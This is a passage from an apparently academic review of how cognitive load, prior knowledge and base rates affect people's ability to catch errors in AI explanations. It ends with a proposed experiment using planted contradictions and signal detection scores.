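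The clinicians' average stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when they saw the tumour's location than when they saw only the diagnosis. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage. The paper's discussion describes a rise in mental demand at the last stage, but its results show a small, non-significant fall. The rise in stress could be a chance finding, because it was the only significant result among six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness and practice could also have affected their answers.

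In the largest of the three studies, the effect depended on whether the AI was right. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications and rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations made the task feel easier when the AI was right. They found this in an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions.

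As Cau and Spano predicted, people found decisions easier when the AI reported high confidence. They also followed the AI more often in those cases, including some where it was wrong. The decisions may have felt easier partly because people had stopped checking. Low cognitive load can therefore mean either that an explanation is clear or that the reader has stopped judging it.

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because their explanations did different things. The egg explanations showed people which settings to change, which saved them work, whereas marking a tumour gave clinicians another claim to compare with the image. The studies also used different questions, and stress is not the same as load. A clinician can find an explanation easy to read and still be stressed because a marked tumour makes the consequences of a mistake more vivid.

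### Measuring load

Researchers have several ways to measure load, and some of the common measures capture ability or willingness instead.

| Measure | What it records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding a task felt | Success, mood, choice of scales |
| Single difficulty rating | How hard a decision felt | Skipping the check |
| Response time | How long a decision took | Length of the text, interruptions |
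| Eye tracking | Where people look, and for how long | Looking without comparing |
| Brain signals, pupil size | Physical signs of effort | Intrusive equipment |
| Working-memory test | How much a person can hold in mind | Writing things down |
| Need for cognition | How much a person likes effortful thinking | Self-image |
| Dual task | How much a second task harms the first | A second task that is too easy |

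Questionnaires are easy to give, but people answer them after the task, when they may already have a sense of how well they did. They also rate the task as a whole, so a doctor who rates a diagnosis six out of seven for difficulty may have found the explanation confusing or the patient's case hard. Comparing the same cases with and without explanations, in random order, would separate these two sources of difficulty.

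Response time is easy to record without disturbing anyone, but hard to interpret. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the text explanations took longest to read, but this doesn't show that people checked them most thoroughly. Final choices that took more than 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those under two seconds, presumably because people hesitated over the difficult cases. The clinicians who judged ultrasound images also took longer when the AI's confidence was low. This looks more like real checking because they also agreed with the AI less often in those cases.

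Eye tracking can show which parts of an explanation a person never looked at. It would have shown whether participants saw the hidden instruction, and Spillner and colleagues consider using it in future, but they worry that people who have to install tracking software will read more carefully than usual. Even a perfect recording of the doctor looking at the ferritin value and the weight gain would not show whether the doctor compared them.

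Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, consider physical measures of cognitive load effective but too intrusive for everyday settings. These measures include pupil size and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. They cite a study by Peck and colleagues that used fNIRS together with the NASA-TLX and found no difference in load between bar charts and pie charts, although many people believe that pie charts are harder to read. Because the study compared charts, we can only assume that the method would work as well for an AI explanation such as a paragraph of medical reasoning.

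Working-memory tests measure a person's capacity, so they don't show how much of it an explanation uses. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested the working memory of 215 people in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*. Participants saw three to six numbers, one at a time, in different boxes of a three-by-three grid, then had to recall which number was in which box. They also rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to understand how an AI detects skin cancer, sets the price of car insurance or selects posts for a social media feed. Test scores were unrelated to any of these ratings.

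That result is about how much people want explanations, since participants did not have to read or check any. People with poor working memory may want explanations as much as anyone else but find them harder to use. Participants considered explanations more important for skin cancer and insurance than for social media. This fits the cost-benefit account, because more was at stake, but rating an explanation as important takes much less effort than checking it.

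Bancilhon and colleagues found better evidence that working memory matters for reasoning, although their study did not involve AI explanations. Participants read how common a disease was and how often a test for it came back positive, then had to work out how many people would test positive and how many of those would have the disease. They also took a working-memory test, in which they memorized sequences of four to six pictures while solving simple sums. Of the people with above-average scores on this test, 52% solved the disease problem exactly, compared with 35% of the others.

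The gap appeared mainly among people who had only text. When participants saw the numbers as a grid of small figures, one for each person, the two groups did not differ significantly. People with lower working memory made smaller errors with the grid than with the text. An AI explanation that showed 20 coloured figures out of 100 might help more readers consider a 20% base rate than a sentence would, though this still needs testing.

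### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Because the trait concerns willingness to think, someone can score high and still have a small working memory. People who like thinking should be more inclined to check an AI, but the evidence for this is mixed.

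Vasconcelos and colleagues expected that drawing the AI's path would make less difference to people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking, because they would check the answer anyway. They found no such pattern in the large mazes, though they did find it in the medium ones in an unplanned analysis. They suggest that large mazes are so tiring that even people who enjoy thinking give up.

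Cau and Spano divided their participants into two groups by need for cognition. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the loan decisions. Dividing people this way separates some who have nearly identical scores, but the result was the same when the researchers used the exact scores. Both groups also ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, although Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to rank it last.

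Some earlier studies did find differences. Cau and Spano report that, in a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition performed worse at choosing healthier ingredients with an AI's help and found the task more mentally demanding. Millecamp and colleagues studied explanations of music recommendations. When users had to open the explanations themselves, the explanations raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered that of people with a high one. In a follow-up study, where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition made no difference. The trait may therefore matter most when people have to decide whether to look at an explanation, and may be a poor predictor of how well they check one they can already see.

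### Adding load with a second task

The studies of eggs, ultrasound images and loans measured the load that people reported while they worked. They can show that an explanation changes load, but not that load causes people to miss errors. If people who report a high load also make more mistakes, harder cases may have caused both. To test whether load causes people to miss errors, researchers have to impose it on some people at random.

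The usual method is a dual task, in which people do a second task alongside the first. If their performance on the first task drops, that task needed the attention the second one took away. Bancilhon and colleagues used this method with the disease problem. Participants saw four dots on a three-by-three grid for 0.85 seconds, solved the problem while remembering the dots, and then reproduced the pattern. Lesage and colleagues had found that remembering a similar pattern made such problems harder for psychology students in a laboratory.

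Having to remember the dot pattern had no visible effect online. In the first experiment, with 299 people, 42% of those who had to remember the pattern solved the problem exactly, compared with 41% of those who did not.

The two groups were not quite comparable, because the people who had to remember the dots had higher working-memory scores. More people with low scores may have dropped out of the harder version, which would have hidden an effect. Bancilhon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 152 people, after a practice round, solved one problem with the dots and another without. The result was similar, as 41% of answers were exact with the dots and 38% without, so a difference between the groups cannot fully explain the lack of a clear effect.

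Bancilhon and colleagues offer several other possible reasons. The pattern may have been too easy to remember. In the second experiment, people placed 3.56 of the 4 dots correctly on average, while guessing would have given about 1.8. Participants earned a bonus for remembering the pattern, so some may have written it down, which nobody could prevent online. The participants were also more varied than Lesage and colleagues' students. The researchers also excluded people whose memory of the dots was unusually poor, which is normal practice but may have removed some of those who had the most trouble doing both tasks.

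The failure shows that a dual task works only if it uses up attention. Researchers have to verify this before they can treat a null result as evidence that people can solve such problems without attention. Bancilhon and colleagues suggest adjusting the difficulty to each participant. Castro and colleagues did this in a study of driving by first finding the level at which each person got 75% of the second task right. Another option is a task that gives participants nothing to write down. For example, Borgo and colleagues had people pick out the names of fruits from a list of words moving across the screen while looking at charts.

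## How the three limits combine and how a study can separate them

Doctors would probably find more mistakes than patients would in an AI's explanation of a diagnosis, but comparing the two groups would not show why, because doctors have three advantages that could each explain the difference. They know more medical facts. They have seen many patients, so they have a better idea of how common each disease is. And they can take in the chain from ferritin to oxygen at a glance, which leaves them more attention for the rest of the record.

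### Why the factors are entangled

The three factors also affect one another within a single reader. A reader who learns that an underactive thyroid causes weight gain now knows of a rival cause, which makes iron deficiency seem less probable. A reader who is almost sure of the diagnosis has little reason to read the explanation closely. A distracted doctor who fails to recall the fact about the thyroid will judge the explanation much as a patient would.

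The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests how the factors could combine. In its simple form, people check an AI's answer if $p \times d \times V > C$. The probability $p$ that the AI is wrong depends partly on how probable the reader thinks the cited cause is. The probability $d$ that a check would correct an error depends largely on domain knowledge. The cost $C$ of checking rises when the reader has little attention to spare. If a right answer is worth 50 cents ($V$), four invented readers would gain the following from a check:

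| Reader | AI is wrong ($p$) | Check corrects the error ($d$) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting novice | 10% | 20% | 1 cent |
| Trusting expert | 10% | 80% | 4 cents |
| Doubtful novice | 40% | 20% | 4 cents |
| Doubtful expert | 40% | 80% | 16 cents |

If people would pay 5 cents to avoid the effort of checking, only the doubtful expert checks. The trusting novice would need both more knowledge and more doubt to check. If a ringing phone raised the amount to 20 cents, nobody would check, and a researcher who tested people only while the phone was ringing would wrongly conclude that knowledge makes no difference.

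Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. To measure an interaction, researchers have to cross the factors, which means testing every combination of their levels. Of the experiments that come closest to this, only one, on air traffic control, used AI explanations.

### Explanations and expertise in air traffic control

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 expert controllers with an average of 15 years of operational experience and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that were about to come too close to one another. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes. In the other, they also saw a heatmap, based on the alternatives the algorithm had tried, that showed safe course changes in green and dangerous ones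 in red.

Participants wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers calculated workload as the strength of theta waves at the front of the head divided by that of alpha waves further back, because theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with mental effort. Workload was significantly lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034). The reduction seemed to be about equal for experts and students, with no sign of an interaction with expertise (p = 0.939).

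With 21 people, however, the experiment could have missed a large interaction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' reductions in workload, calculated from the published test statistics, extends to more than one and a half times the average reduction. The data are therefore compatible with one group's workload falling seven times as much as the other's. The experts were also 19 years older than the students on average, so an effect of age could have hidden an effect of expertise or been mistaken for one.

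Cartocci and colleagues did not record how quickly or accurately the controllers resolved conflicts, so it is unclear whether workload fell because the controllers understood the situation better or because they checked less. In interviews, the experts preferred the version without the heatmap, fearing that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information. The experiment measured load but did not vary it, so it can't show how load affects a controller's judgement.

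### Skill under a second task

An experiment on rail control did vary cognitive load, though it involved no AI or explanations. In *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance*, Brouwers, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) had 59 students who had never worked in rail control watch a simplified track display for 20 minutes and redirect trains that were on the wrong line. For the last ten minutes, the students also had to write down each train's number and the time it appeared. The researchers grouped the students by how well they picked out useful cues, such as road hazards, in a set of driving tasks.

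The second task slowed the students who were worse at using cues, while the others' response times stayed fairly steady. The weaker group's workload ratings also rose more. Tiredness could have caused this pattern, because the second task always came last. But in an earlier experiment, where 58 other students worked with the same trains and had no second task, the stronger and weaker cue users slowed down at similar rates.

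In that earlier experiment, the students who were better with cues had responded more slowly, after 2.1 seconds compared with 1.5. Students had seven seconds to decide about each train, and Brouwers and colleagues think the slower ones had noticed that they could take their time. If so, they may have coped with the second task because they had spare time, not because they needed less attention for each train. Accuracy can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because about two thirds of the students made at most one error with 67 trains. A study of AI explanations would need errors subtle enough for readers to miss.

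### Knowledge and belief under load

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether knowledge protects readers from the effects of cognitive load. Gilbert argued in 1991 that people at first believe everything they understand and need effort to reject it afterwards. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, suspected that this was true only of statements people know nothing about.

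In their first experiment, 36 psychology students read 96 short statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". For half the statements, a tone sounded along with that word, and the students had to press a key to stop it. Later they answered questions about the statements under time pressure. They could judge some of the false statements from what they already knew ("Soft soap is edible"), but were unsure about others ("Tooth paste contains sulfur").

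| False statements | Correct without the tone | Correct with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Little relevant knowledge | 55% | 45% |
| Strong relevant knowledge | 83% | 79% |

The ten-point drop was significant, and the four-point drop narrowly missed significance. The tone made no significant difference for true statements. Knowledge therefore seems to have reduced the harm from load, but with only 36 people, the experiment doesn't show that knowledge eliminated it.

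The tone sounded while the students were reading the label "true" or "false", so it may have interfered with learning the label rather than with judging the statement. Anyone who already knows that soap is inedible doesn't need the label. Richter and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used only familiar topics and gave no labels. Students later judged 82% of the statements correctly whether or not the tone had sounded.

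A third experiment suggests that people notice false statements even when they have no reason to look for them. Students judged whether the last word of a statement was spelled correctly. They took 0.89 seconds to confirm a correct spelling when the statement was false and 0.74 seconds when it was true. Abendroth and Richter report that a later study found similar effects for statements that conflict with people's opinions on questions such as whether the internet has made people more isolated or more sociable.

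If this carries over to AI explanations, a doctor distracted by a ringing phone should still notice the error if an explanation claims that low iron causes weight gain. But the iron explanation omits the weight gain, so there is no false claim to notice. Knowledge may therefore protect busy readers much better from false statements than from omissions.

Load also matters when an argument is faulty but its conclusion is believable. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys (2006) asked 308 students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. In half of the problems, either a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion or an invalid argument had a believable one. For example, "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Before each problem, some students memorized a complicated pattern of four dots, some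 memorized a simple row of three dots, and some memorized nothing.

Memorizing dots had no effect on problems where logic and belief agreed. Where they conflicted, performance got worse as the pattern got harder. Compared with no dots, the complicated pattern lowered performance in all three groups, by 13% among students with high working-memory scores, 16% among those in the middle and 22% among those with low scores. The drops did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment does not show that load affects people with less working memory more.

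The complicated pattern was much like the one that had no visible effect in the online experiments by Bancilhon and colleagues. People in the two studies also remembered the patterns almost equally well, placing on average 3.54 and 3.56 of the four dots correctly. Researchers therefore can't tell from good recall of the dots whether a second task is using up attention.

De Neys told students to ignore their beliefs, but readers of an AI explanation should use theirs, because what they believe about a disease is evidence about the diagnosis. Still, the result suggests that cognitive load will impair their judgment most when the cited cause is plausible but the reasoning behind it is not.

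Time pressure can have a similarly selective effect on how people judge explanations. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, found that people who had to answer quickly accepted more explanations that wrongly give nature a purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They made no more mistakes with other false explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so the hurry had not simply made them say yes more often. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) studied physical scientists, who explicitly reject such explanations, and concluded that thinking in terms of purposes is a default that survives their training.

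### CoAX, a model of memory and attention

Researchers can't easily change a person's memory without also changing their attention, but they can in a computer model. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents such a model of how people learn to predict an AI's answers from feature attributions. The researchers based it on 20 students who thought aloud while working, then fitted it to the answers of 335 people recruited online.

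Participants saw five attributes of a wine, a patch of forest or a person, and predicted which of two labels the AI had chosen. Some saw no explanation, some saw bars showing how important each attribute was to the AI, and others also saw which label each attribute favoured. Those who saw both importance and direction mostly added up the bars on each side roughly. Of those who saw only importance, some guessed the directions and then added up the bars, while others recalled earlier cases that were similar in the most important attributes. A few looked only at the pattern of the bars and ignored the attributes' values, such as the wine's alcohol content.

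For the strategies that rely on earlier cases, CoAX works as follows:

1. It gives each earlier case an activation, $A = -\lambda \ln(\Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the case and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting.
2. It drops every case whose activation is below a threshold $\rho$, because the person can no longer recall it.
3. It gives each remaining case a weight, $S = e^{-\alpha d + A}$, where $d$ is the case's distance from the new one and $\alpha$ sets how much distance matters.
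4. It adds up the weights of the recalled cases with each label. A label's share of the total is the probability that the person chooses it.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.5, so a case's weight falls with the square root of its age. A case from 16 units of time ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from 4 units ago. The researchers let the threshold vary from person to person, between −2.8 and −1.5. By the formula for activation, someone with a threshold of −2.8 can recall cases up to about 270 units old, compared with about 20 for someone with a threshold of −1.5.

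The model represents attention as $k$, the number of attributes a person takes into account, from one to four. A person with a $k$ of 2 might compare wines only by alcohol and sulphates.

Average accuracy in the simulations correlated with that of real people at 0.988 across the conditions. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the simulated people had the same mixture of strategies and settings estimated from the real ones. A harder test is how well the model accounts for one person's answers. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each adjustable setting. A lower BIC is better.

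| Explanation shown | CoAX | Best of three standard machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Importance and direction | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX did slightly better than the alternatives in two conditions, but in the third, where people saw full attributions, a small neural network did clearly better by this measure. Without the penalty, CoAX fits best in all three. Its advantage is that its settings, unlike a neural network's, have a psychological meaning.

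When the researchers varied those settings, simulated people who forgot more made more mistakes, but the number of attributes they attended to had no consistent effect. Attention may still matter to real readers. One or two attributes may be enough to predict most of the AI's answers, so looking at more would add little. The task also didn't require people to search for contradictions, where missing a single detail can change the result.

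CoAX covers only part of the problem, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics that people would know little about and didn't add a second task. A next experiment could have people predict the AI's answers while remembering dots. The fitted threshold $\rho$ should rise if load makes people forget, and $k$ should fall if load narrows their attention.

### A study that crosses all three factors

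The following design would vary knowledge, probability and load separately. The readers are laypeople and the diseases are invented, so nobody starts with relevant knowledge. Each reader judges 96 short AI explanations of diagnoses, each shown beside the patient's record and a panel of reference facts.

Half of the explanations contain a planted contradiction. For example, if an invented illness called Velt's disease causes weight loss, the sound version of an explanation cites the patient's weight loss as a typical sign, and the faulty version cites weight gain. The patient's record matches the explanation in both versions, so readers can detect the error only by using the medical fact. Each reader sees one version, and the two are equally long and fluent.

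To vary prior knowledge, the study teaches each reader a random half of the relevant facts a few days before the test. All the facts also appear in the reference panel. Without the panel, readers who hadn't learned a fact could only guess, so the added load of a second task could hardly lower their accuracy. Load would then seem to harm only the readers who had learned the fact.

**Probability.** Before the main task, readers go through the records of a clinic's past patients, in which some diseases are common and others rare. The study randomly varies which diseases are common for each reader. Records are better than percentages here because the students in the experiment with urns and white balls largely ignored the percentages they read.

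To vary cognitive load, the study has readers memorize either a complicated pattern of four dots or a simple row of three before each explanation. Everyone follows the same procedure, and only the difficulty of the pattern changes.

These choices give eight combinations, with six faulty and six sound explanations in each. Readers say whether the explanation contradicts itself, the record or the reference facts, and if it does, they mark the sentence. The study must not ask them whether the diagnosis is right, because a reader who thinks Velt's disease is common could reasonably accept the diagnosis despite a mistake in the explanation. For the same reason, the AI's diagnosis should be right equally often in the faulty and the sound explanations.

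A few additional explanations should contain contradictions that anyone can spot, such as giving the patient's temperature as normal in one sentence and high in the next. Because the taught facts don't help readers spot these, if readers still caught more of them in topics they had studied, the lessons would have changed something besides knowledge, such as their interest in the topic.

The researchers would also have to show that the dots use up attention. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* reports experiments on memory and cooperation in which a second task had almost no effect. Its researchers point out that it would be circular to conclude from this that the task was too easy, because then no result could count against the theory. They tested separately whether the task disrupts working memory, and a study of AI explanations should do the same before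 it starts. It could also measure each reader's working-memory capacity, as *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* did with people judging scientific explanations under load.

### Why detection needs two scores

Someone who flags every explanation will find all the planted contradictions, so a study needs to measure both the share of contradictions people find (the hit rate) and the share of sound explanations they wrongly flag (the false-alarm rate). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, turns these rates into two separate scores.

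The theory assumes that every explanation gives the reader some sense that something is wrong. This sense varies from one explanation to the next in a bell curve, and is stronger on average when there is a contradiction. The reader flags an explanation if the sense exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound explanations, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is how far the reader's level for flagging lies above the midpoint between those averages. With $H$ as the hit rate and $F$ as the false-alarm rate,

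$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(80\%) = 0.84$ and $z(20\%) = -0.84$. A $d'$ of 0 means the reader can't tell faulty explanations from sound ones. The reader tends to accept explanations when $c$ is positive and to flag them when it is negative.

In an invented example, readers have these results:

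| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dots | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Complicated dots | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Under load, the readers discriminate less well and also accept more. Hits fall by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. According to the formulas, they would have fallen to 58% if only the criterion had changed, and to 74% if only sensitivity had changed. Most of the additional missed contradictions therefore come from a greater willingness to accept.

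The remedy depends on which problem readers have. Readers who have trouble telling flawed explanations from sound ones need a clearer explanation or more time. Readers who accept explanations too easily might need only a warning that some contain mistakes, though the warning would also make them flag more explanations that are sound.

In the *EduPanel* study, experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct assessments. By the same formulas, their $d'$ was about 1.13 and their $c$ about 0.72, so they could tell errors from correct assessments moderately well but had a strong tendency to accept the AI's assessments.

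In the three-factor study, learning a fact should mainly raise $d'$. A common disease should mainly raise $c$, because readers who find the diagnosis believable will want stronger evidence of a problem before they object. Load could affect both. If knowledge protects readers as it did in the experiments by Richter and colleagues, load should lower $d'$ less for facts that readers have learned than for facts they have to look up. These predictions come from work on ordinary statements and may not hold for AI explanations.

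With only six explanations of each type, a reader may well find all six contradictions, and a hit rate of 100% would make $d'$ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of explanations, which turns 6 out of 6 into 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. A statistical model that analyses all readers' answers together is better still.

### What ratings and reliance would miss

Average ratings can look the same whether or not readers can detect errors. Suppose that readers rate equal numbers of sound and faulty explanations, giving 5 points out of 6 to those they accept and 2 to those they flag. Readers who accept 80% of the sound explanations and 20% of the faulty ones give an average rating of 3.5. So do readers who accept half of each at random. Comparing the average ratings for sound and faulty explanations would distinguish the two groups, but this isn't possible in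 most studies of AI explanations because they contain no planted errors.

Reliance has a different weakness, because readers who spot a mistake in the explanation may still accept the diagnosis, just like those who miss it. Reliance can't replace a measure of detection, but it remains important because doctors' decisions affect patients. The study should therefore record both. Half of the readers should judge the diagnosis before looking for contradictions and the other half afterwards, because the search could itself make people more sceptical of the diagnosis.

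### How many readers the study would need

Detecting an interaction requires a much larger sample than detecting a simple effect. If each reader took part in only one of the eight combinations, the researchers would need about 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between readers with and without load. They would need about 500 to detect an interaction of the same size between load and knowledge, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which is uncertain. They would need about 2,000 to detect an interaction half as large.

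A study needs fewer participants if every reader sees every combination, because the researchers can then compare each reader's responses across combinations. Richter and colleagues calculated a 79% chance of detecting even a medium-sized four-way interaction with 36 students, each of whom saw every combination. In their second experiment, with 38 students, the chance was only 58% for an interaction that involved a comparison between groups.

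These figures still look optimistic for planted contradictions, because a reader's $d'$ is very uncertain when estimated from a few explanations. With six faulty and six sound ones and the rates in the invented example, its standard error is above 0.8. Suppose that load lowers $d'$ by 0.4 for facts readers have to look up and by 0.2 for facts they have learned. Detecting this difference would take roughly 280 readers who each judge all 96 explanations. Detecting an equally large three-way interaction, in which the protection from knowledge also depends on how common the disease is, would take about 1,100. Real differences between readers would raise both numbers. A sensible study would plan for the two-way interactions and treat the three-way one as exploratory.

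The researchers should write many different contradictions and test them in advance. If only five planted contradictions were hard to find, the result might depend on the wording of those five, however many people took part.

Language models could help with that test. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) repeated five earlier studies of explanations with 14 models in place of the participants, and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanation types. The rankings tended to agree, though for some models and tasks the agreement was uncertain. Researchers could use a model to check whether a planted contradiction is detectable at all and whether a supposedly sound explanation contains an accidental one.

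Models can't yet replace the readers. Kenny and colleagues note that asking one model many times does not establish that its answers vary like those of different people, who differ in expertise and attention. They also expect models to reproduce the order of the results better than the exact averages. An interaction depends on the sizes of differences, so a model could rank every condition correctly and still get the interaction wrong.

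A follow-up study could use real diseases and include doctors. Researchers can't assign medical training at random, but they could teach laypeople the facts that the contradictions depend on, then compare them with doctors who know the same facts. If the doctors still found more contradictions, the difference would have to come from something other than knowing those facts, such as better knowledge of base rates, more spare attention or a habit of checking.
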